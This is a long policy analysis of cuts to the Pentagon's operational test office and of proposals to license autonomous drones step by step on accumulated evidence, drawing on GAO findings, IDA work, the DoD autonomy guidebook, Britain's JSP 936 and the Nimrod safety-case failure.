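The complaint about delay is stronger than the evidence for it. Jones acknowledges in a footnote that GAO's 2015 study found few significant disputes between the office and the programs it oversaw, and he says the findings strengthen the argument against cutting the office to gain speed. His better argument is that a process designed for occasional large tests does not suit software that changes every few weeks.

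Jones's preferred remedy is an alternative test pathway that the Senate proposed in 2025, initially for software-intensive programs. The test office would examine data throughout development instead of approving a fixed-format plan before testing could start. It would judge whether there was enough evidence, how quickly the program was learning and what risks remained. The government would own the test data, and the office would have open access to them.

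This arrangement is much like what Tate and Sparrow wanted, but it would need capable reviewers. They would have to keep examining new results as the drone's software went through 25 releases a year, whereas a reviewer who approves a single plan can work on other programs until the test begins. Automation could do part of that work, but someone would still have to decide whether an unexpected result was a fault in the drone or in the test.

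Jones concedes that the smaller office will no longer perform many of its "integrative, cross-service, and anticipatory functions", but he thinks the services and new tools can fill the gap. Some of these functions are among the most important for autonomous systems, so it matters a great deal whether anyone takes them over.

### What former officials fear

Schmidt and Guertin agree that testing has to change. They want more automation, more simulation and smaller tests throughout development. But they object that the Pentagon dismissed experienced people before reliable tools existed to replace them, and could end up without the people or the tools.

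They also argue that less testing could slow the adoption of new weapons. Commanders who do not know a system's limits may hesitate to use it, while those with a clear account of what worked and what failed can judge when to rely on it. This applies especially to AI, which soldiers may distrust when it is right or trust too much when it is wrong, as in the Patriot shootings. The argument is plausible for a cautious commander, but Predator's history suggests that commanders in an urgent war will use a promising system regardless of its test results.

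*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt, Guertin and a third author, 2026) describes how the Pentagon can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. It cites drone prototypes that went from concept to contract award in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. One of its proposals is to let validated evidence from developmental tests count towards operational findings earlier. A drone program could then avoid repeating flights, provided that an independent tester had confirmed that the earlier flights were realistic and that the software had not changed in a way that mattered.

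Zacharias predicted in 2025 that the reduced office would "unquestionably fail". GAO's findings a year later were less severe. The office still oversaw 173 programs, had regained 15 posts and was analysing its workforce and workload. But it had less capacity, and its own staff believed this made undocumented faults more likely.

### Lost capacity and predicted harm

The loss of capacity is well established, because GAO counted the posts and programs and traced the interruption in data access. The action officers' accounts of excessive workloads and missing expertise are also good evidence, although these officers stand to gain from a larger office.

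The harm is still a prediction. Military Times points out that GAO identified a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed case. After one year, the lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance. The office's list shrank by 92 programs. If the office would have caught a serious fault in one in 20 of them, and each missed fault had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public within a year, the chance that none would become public in the first year is 63% (0.995⁹²). These rates are invented, but undocumented faults are by nature slow to appear in the public record.

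The predicted benefit is just as uncertain. GAO studied the effects on staffing and oversight, not whether weapons arrived sooner. Supporters would need to show that programs leaving the list saved time because of the change, and that the faster ones did not need expensive repairs later.

### The removal of public test reports

Outsiders now find it harder to check either prediction. According to POGO, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports on 30 July 2026. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Warren and Norcross objected, writing that the law requires an unclassified version.

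The Pentagon described the removal as a measure to strengthen operational security. 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026) reported that readers now needed a special access card and that officials feared adversaries could use AI to exploit the reports. The concern has some basis, because a model could search thousands of pages for weaknesses that several weapons share. The same kind of cross-program analysis makes the reports useful to testers.

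However, the removal did little to keep the old reports from the public. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who had the addresses, and then published its own copies. Whether future reports are published matters more. The public learned about the minehunting vehicle dispute in such detail because the office printed its own reliability figures next to the Navy's. Without such reports, Congress could still receive the findings, but journalists, researchers and soldiers' families would have to rely on what officials chose to release.

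### How Congress has responded

Congress has tried to protect the office without reversing the reorganisation. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties, including money for outside research centres such as IDA. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. The requirement is open to dispute because "enough" depends on how many programmes the office ought to oversee.

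GAO made no formal recommendations in June 2026, but it suggested several matters for Congress to consider:

- whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs
- whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts
- whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data, so that it does not depend on a contractor's
- whether the office needs more secure workspace for classified programs.

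The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the next annual defence bill, addresses some of these points. It had not become law when its text of 8 December appeared. One section covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The heading of the section in an earlier House version, listed by Bill Sponsor, mentioned only the deputy directors, so lawmakers seem to have added the reports later. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (POGO, 2026).

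Another section of the May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a "test and evaluation repository", a directory of test facilities with their equipment and contact details. A drone company could use it to find a range with the right jammers. This may not be the repository GAO had in mind, because it would not give a reviewer the results of another program's jamming tests.

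The December bill also revises the requirement for an alternative test pathway, sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and provides for test corridors for small drones. Under the House Armed Services Committee's draft, the corridors would cover autonomy software as well as aircraft, and officials would plan for realistic conditions such as the loss of communications and satellite navigation. Such a corridor would let safety, security and performance testers use the same flights. The draft does not specify who would compare their findings across programs.

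## Licensing a system step by step on accumulated evidence

Even if safety, security and performance testers shared the flights in a test corridor, somebody would still have to decide what the results allowed the Army to do with its drone. The Institute for Defense Analyses proposed evidence-based licensure, in which an authority would permit a system to carry out particular missions in particular conditions, then widen or narrow that permission as evidence accumulated. Tate and colleagues described the approach in 2016, and in 2019 Tate called it the best hope of fielding dependable autonomous systems on a reasonable timescale.

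Driving licences work similarly. A new driver's age, training and road test give enough assurance for ordinary driving, although an examiner cannot prove that the driver will never crash. The licence does not cover buses or motorcycles. Tate adds that a car's roadworthiness certificate does not cover off-road military use, so the authorities in effect approve a driver and a vehicle together. A licence for the Army's drone might cover one software version, with operators who have certain training, on reconnaissance flights in certain weather.

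### A dependability case for avoiding obstacles

Suppose the Army wants to claim that its drone will hit an obstacle on fewer than one flight in 10,000 in daylight and light wind over open country. (The figures in this example are invented.) Testers could try to support the claim with 30,000 flights without a collision. A dependability case lets them instead divide the claim into parts and look for suitable evidence for each.

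The drone can hit a fixed obstacle only if it fails to detect the obstacle in time, plans a route too close to it, or strays from the planned route. If each of these failures happens on fewer than one flight in 30,000, the chance that any of them happens on a given flight is below three in 30,000, or one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the failures tend to happen together, because overlap reduces the number of flights with at least one failure.

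| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | What the argument must establish |
|---|---|---|
| The drone detects obstacles in time to avoid them | Results on recorded flights, plus live flights past real poles and wires | The recordings resemble the places where soldiers will fly |
| Its planned route stays at least five metres from every detected obstacle | A mathematical proof about the route planner | The planner in the proof matches the one on the aircraft |
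| It stays within two metres of its planned route | Flight tests in measured wind | The drone knows its own position accurately |

Dividing the claim allows cheaper and more suitable evidence for each part, but it does not reduce the number of trials needed, because each narrower claim is stricter than the original. A computer can run the camera software on 100,000 recorded approaches to obstacles much faster than a crew can fly them, and a proof about the planner needs no flights. Tate and colleagues would also consider the developer's track record, or a component's history in other systems.

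The argument then combines these claims. If the route passes five metres from a pole and the drone strays from it by at most two metres, the drone stays at least three metres from the pole. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can challenge a particular step. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends a very similar method, the assurance case, and calls a challenge to a claim a "defeater". A wire too thin for the camera to pick up would defeat the first claim. An enemy who sent false satellite signals could defeat the last, because the drone might fly ten metres off its route without detecting the error. The safety argument would then depend on a security test, and the officials responsible for each would have to work from the same document.

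The Army's requirements writers would have to write the claims, including prohibitions that the Pentagon now leaves mostly to certifying bodies, and work with safety, security and test officials before the contractor chose a design. Tate and colleagues found that formal requirements are not usually complete, unambiguous and testable enough for this. Under Pentagon instructions, developmental testers are already supposed to start work while others draft the requirements, but according to the guidebook their involvement has often been minimal.

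### From open country to a windy town

Tate and colleagues suggest a possible order for licensing such a drone. The first licence would cover light wind over flat terrain. Separate licences would follow for stronger wind over flat terrain and for light wind among obstacles. A licence for stronger wind among obstacles would come only after those two.

The last step needs its own evidence because two conditions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose strong wind pushes the drone up to six metres off its route. Over open country this does no harm, because the drone can plan to pass every pole at 50 metres. In a town it may have only five metres of clearance. That is enough in light wind, when it strays by two metres at most, but in strong wind it could hit a wall. Thousands of flights without a collision under the two separate licences would not have revealed this danger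 directly, but engineers could have used the drift and clearance measured on those flights to predict it and keep the drone out of narrow streets on windy days.

Licences can also depend on how much the machine does alone. Tate and colleagues expect testers to find some modes of control easier to approve than others. The Army might let the drone plan its own route over fields while an operator steers it near buildings. Experience with the easier mode could later help justify approving the harder one.

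Tate and colleagues imagine a surveillance drone that will eventually work day and night in all weather, but starts with a licence for daytime imaging in fair weather and low wind. Soldiers could receive it as soon as its permitted uses were worth having, and its flights in service would then supply evidence for wider use. Units would have to record those flights and send the data to testers, on top of their ordinary duties.

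Wind can rise above the licensed limit in mid-flight, so even the first licence would need a claim about what the drone does when that happens. It might land, turn back or alert its operator, and testers would have to try each response in wind stronger than the licence allows.

Tate assigns the decision to "a certifying authority" but does not name one. An authority that licensed the drone would have to make smaller and much more frequent decisions than the milestone decision authority does. Commanders would have to accept the licence's limits, but a commander with troops in danger might have good reason to fly in winds the licence forbids. The Army would need a rule about who can allow such flights and a record of what happened on them, or the licence would stop limiting how the drone is used once an emergency arose.

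### Scoring the drone against an independent standard

To compare thousands of flights, testers need a consistent way to judge them. Tate and colleagues use the software-testing term "oracle" for an outside standard of correct behaviour. Their oracle has three parts, which they liken to an answer key, a grader and a score. For the drone, the answer key might be a minimum distance of three metres from every solid object. The grader would compare the drone's recorded path with a surveyed map, and the score would be its closest approach to any object on each flight.

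The obstacle map used for scoring has to come from a source other than the drone. If testers built it from what the drone's own camera detected, the map would omit any wire the camera missed, and they would give full marks to a flight that nearly hit that wire.

Judging a flight afterwards is much easier than flying it. Tate and colleagues point out that choosing a good path through rough ground may be hard, but anyone can recognise that getting stuck is a bad result. Testers can therefore score behaviour in situations that nobody planned. A graded score can also give early warning. If the drone's closest approach shrinks from 4.5 metres to 3.2 over several software versions, testers can see the decline even though the drone still passes every test.

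The same method works on individual components. One check might test whether the camera recognised a pole, and another whether air speed stayed within 3% of its target. An experienced person may have to score some checks, such as whether the drone requested help from its operator at a sensible moment.

Tate and colleagues want to use these standards from the first simulations to the finished aircraft. In their proposed testbed, an idealised model can stand in for any component that does not exist yet. Testers could run the real route planner with perfect simulated vision, then swap in the real camera software. If collisions began only after the swap, they would check the camera software first.

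The standard itself can contain mistakes. For example, a key that covered only distance would reward a drone for refusing to enter the town. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that checking the scoring rules, simulations and dependability cases would take considerable work.

A government test organisation would have to own the answer key, because a contractor that wrote it could make its own drone look good. The test organisation would also need to hold the flight records, or at least control access to them, so that safety and security officials could examine them without asking the program office. Tate went further in 2019 and called for ending the distinctions between systems engineering, developmental testing, operational testing, acceptance testing and reassessment after deployment. That would be hard to reconcile with federal law, which gives the operational test office a separate role.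 Sharing the records while keeping independent evaluators would achieve part of this aim.

### Monitoring, relicensing and recall

Developers can move some of these checks into the drone. A run-time monitor might measure the distance to the nearest object during flight and make the drone climb if the object is too close. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook warns that the boundary between safe and unsafe states is hard to define and to check in real time, and that the monitor uses computing power.

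The monitor needs testing too, as the Boeing 787 fault showed. Testers also have to find out whether it fails at the same moments as the software it watches. Suppose the planner chooses a dangerous route on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such route in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, the drone will crash on about one flight in 100,000. But if the planner and the monitor use the same camera, and half of the dangerous routes involve wires that the camera cannot see, the monitor will miss all of those and the drone will crash on about one flight in 2,000.

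This problem affects every attempt to license a whole drone by combining approvals for its parts. Tate and colleagues found that even the safety literature, the most advanced part of the field, offered few concrete methods for combining those approvals.

A licence also has to reflect changes to the system. If the drone learns in service or receives an upgrade, testers would repeat earlier tests and look for new faults. They might do this at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. The new licence could be wider than the old one or cover different conditions. If it were narrower, the Army might restore the original software it fielded. Tate and colleagues suggest a monitor could also trigger a "recall" of a unit whose decisions increasingly diverged from the standard.

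An army that let 20 drones learn separately would soon have 20 different systems, each needing its own licence. It could avoid this by collecting their data, retraining one model and testing that model before sending it to all of them. The guidebook also suggests isolating safety-critical code so that changes elsewhere need less testing. This would help with an update to how the drone stores its pictures, but not much with a retrained camera model, because the whole claim about obstacles depends on that model.

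Withdrawing a licence would take a working drone away from soldiers, possibly in wartime. The licensing authority would need prompt data from the units, staff who could interpret it, and the power to ground a fleet over a commander's objections. If the program office held this power, using it would mean declaring its own product unfit.

### What the Pentagon requires and what it recommends

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook includes most elements of licensure. It recommends assurance cases, run-time monitors, continuous testing by a single team, and further testing after the military accepts a system. It also describes "task-based certification", which is close to IDA's idea. Officials would approve a system for limited operations and specific tasks, as they would a human trainee, and approve it for more as it matured. They could withhold approval for tasks in which it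 had not proved trustworthy.

All of this is optional, as the guidebook describes itself as "not a directive". It also excludes organisational roles and responsibilities from its scope, so a program manager who liked task-based certification would not learn from it who should certify the drone or who could withdraw the certificate. The guidebook cautions that Pentagon policy does not always support continuous testing, and that it may be optimistic to expect contractor, developmental and operational testing to be merged with operator training.

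The binding rules cover less. The directive on autonomous weapons requires senior reviews and repeat tests, and it requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for further testing. That duty resembles part of relicensing, but the excerpt reprinted in the guidebook does not suspend permission to use the weapon while the testing is outstanding. For systems outside the directive, such as the Army's unarmed drone, the guidebook only recommends applying the same principles.

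The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress requested, supports a similar change in stronger terms. It calls for a "strategic shift" from testing built around acquisition to continuous development, continuous testing and continuous assessment of adversaries. The board wanted this partly because the military learns a great deal about a system's performance after formal testing ends. It therefore wanted testing to continue into training and operations, and also to start earlier, alongside development of the underlying technology.

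The board's recommendations are not binding. Its task included assessing whether a single office should oversee developmental and operational testing, and its summary recommends refining the roles of the existing oversight organisations. Nine months later, the cuts to the operational test office left fewer people to do the continuous work the board wanted.

### Britain's compulsory rules

Britain has put more of the approach into binding policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, defines dependability as how far a user can rely on a system's "safe, secure and correct operation" in a given context. It covers AI that the ministry builds or buys for defence needs, from autonomous vehicles to personnel software. The word "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice:

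| Subject | What teams must do | What teams should do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Define the approved conditions, test across them, and show safe behaviour outside them | Analyse how people and other systems nearby might behave, including enemies |
| Evidence | Keep training, test and verification data separate | Support any claim that they have tested enough |
| Updates | Test both existing and new behaviour | Maintain the links between requirements and code |
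| Use | Monitor performance and surroundings, and withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably | Have an expert check AI output that supports risky decisions |
| Suppliers | Require proof of competence | Consider long-term access to data and algorithms in contracts |

Together, the compulsory items come close to a licence with limits and a provision for recall. They also require teams to include security risks, such as tampered training data, in their wider safety cases. Retesting depends on long-term access to a supplier's data, but that access is only recommended.

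JSP 936 adds an approval based on ethical risk, which includes physical harm, but it does not create a licensing authority or replace existing safety and security procedures. Projects with the two highest risk ratings go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A senior defence committee might handle the next level down, and individual organisations such as the Army oversee the rest. The rating measures the risk that remains after safeguards, so a project team that overestimates how well its safeguards work could send a dangerous system to a less senior official.

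The ministry's cover note also softens the compulsory wording by describing the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for users of a set of military AI ethics cards, the second part of JSP 936 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk but is not available to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot see how teams are supposed to reach the ratings. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a further handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre, which tells developers to manage AI risks continuously.

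The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers the first year of putting these rules into practice. Seventeen organisations, including the three armed services, had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who submits an annual statement backed by evidence. These officers set up procedures and do not test or certify systems themselves. The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". Every organisation named the shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge, and some complained of inconsistent contract terms. The document is the ministry's summary of its organisations' self-reports and contains no figures on whether the rules prevented failures or saved time.

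### Nimrod and the danger of arguing for a known answer

Britain also has the best-known example of a safety argument that failed. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument of the kind that IDA later generalised. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the work as a paperwork exercise to confirm that assumption, and they missed a danger they should have found.

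A drone program could repeat the mistake. The contractor would probably write much of the dependability case, the program office would want a licence by a set date, and both would look for evidence that the drone was ready. A neat diagram of claims and sub-claims could make thin evidence look thorough. Step-by-step licensing might even encourage complacency. After two years of safe flights over open country, officials could start to treat the drone as safe in general, much as the Nimrod team had trusted an old aircraft.

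IDA's approach offers some protection against this. Testers score the drone against a standard they set before the flight, so a bad result is harder to explain away. Flights in service keep producing evidence that can contradict the case. Officials could also assign an outside team to find defeaters, and judge that team by what it finds.

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a safety analysis done before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The program had already completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews when a team of experts analysed how the aircraft, its software and its operators might interact dangerously. The experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For instance, they found that the manoeuvre meant to hand control safely from the software to a person might not be safe. This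 single case does not show how many of the issues would have caused an accident, but it shows that many safety-critical issues can remain after a program completes its mandatory reviews.

An independent reviewer must have time, access to the raw data and no stake in the delivery date. Appointing one is not enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, whose work Haddon-Cave also criticised.

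### One licence, several signatures

If one authority granted every licence, a powerful program office could focus its pressure on that authority. The safety and cybersecurity officials who can now refuse approval might become advisers whom the authority could overrule.

Tate presents licensure as an extension of what safety and security organisations already do. The Army could set up a board on which each official signed for the claims in their own field, and the licence could cover only the uses they all approved. Partial licences might even make it easier for officials to refuse approval, because refusing one use would not stop the whole program. A cybersecurity official who doubted a drone's resistance to jamming, for example, could approve training flights but not use near the enemy.

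This flexibility also creates a risk that officials who would never approve the finished drone in one step might approve ten small extensions that each seemed reasonable. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in ten decisions being a serious mistake would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The board would need to re-examine the whole case from time to time, as well as the latest change, and be as ready to narrow a licence as to widen it.

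### Paying for tests that never finish

Continuous testing is difficult to budget for because nobody knows in advance how often the drone will change or how much each change will affect. Department of Defense guidance lists continuing costs for people, test facilities and data analysis, and warns that contracts may not provide adequate support. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free". The budget needs to cover training, skills and technical assurance.

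As an invented example, suppose a full retest costs $2 million and the Army updates the drone's software every three months for ten years. Forty full retests would cost $80 million. If half of the updates affected only isolated code and needed just $200,000 of checks each, the total would fall to $44 million. The example shows why the contractor's early design choices affect testing costs years later.

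The Army could budget for a permanent test team, a simulator and a set number of range days each year, much as it does for maintenance. When money ran short, it could postpone extensions to the licence and limit the drone to the uses it had already tested. That would control the cost, but soldiers would wait longer for improvements, and an enemy might learn to exploit a weakness in the old software.

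Someone would also have to control this budget after the development program ended. The program office might spend it on the next upgrade, and the units that used the drones might prefer to spend it on fuel and spare parts. A separate fund under the service's test command would protect the testers better, but the command would have to compete with other military needs for money each year. A licence that expired without a retest would give the service a strong reason to pay, but a budget dispute could then ground useful drones.

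### Has a defence program shown that it works?

Several parts of the approach have been used before. Safety cases were standard practice for software-controlled systems long before 2016, and the experts' review of the uncrewed aircraft shows that structured analysis can find faults that mandatory reviews miss. There is much less experience with the full sequence, in which an authority grants a narrow licence, widens it based on shared evidence and withdraws it when the evidence changes.

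Tate and colleagues presented a framework in 2016 but did not report a trial of it. They wrote that testing had not advanced enough to support fielding systems that learn, and that their testbed needed more detailed work before anyone could build it. Tate's 2019 summary does not report a trial either. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes task-based certification without mentioning a weapon that has gone through it, and for further reading it refers to a paper about requirements for information systems. The Ministry of Defence's report on its first year with JSP 936 does not describe a system whose approved uses grew as evidence accumulated. A program may have done this in secret or under another name, so the lack of a public example is not evidence that the approach fails.

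An unarmed reconnaissance drone would be a sensible first trial, since its failures would usually do less harm than those of a weapon. Before each extension of the licence, the testers could publish the failure rate they expected, or at least lodge it with an outside body. They could then compare that prediction with the failure rate in service, and compare the time and money spent with those of a similar drone that went through separate approvals. The trial would also have to last until the authority faced a case for withdrawing the licence while the Army still wanted to fly the drone.
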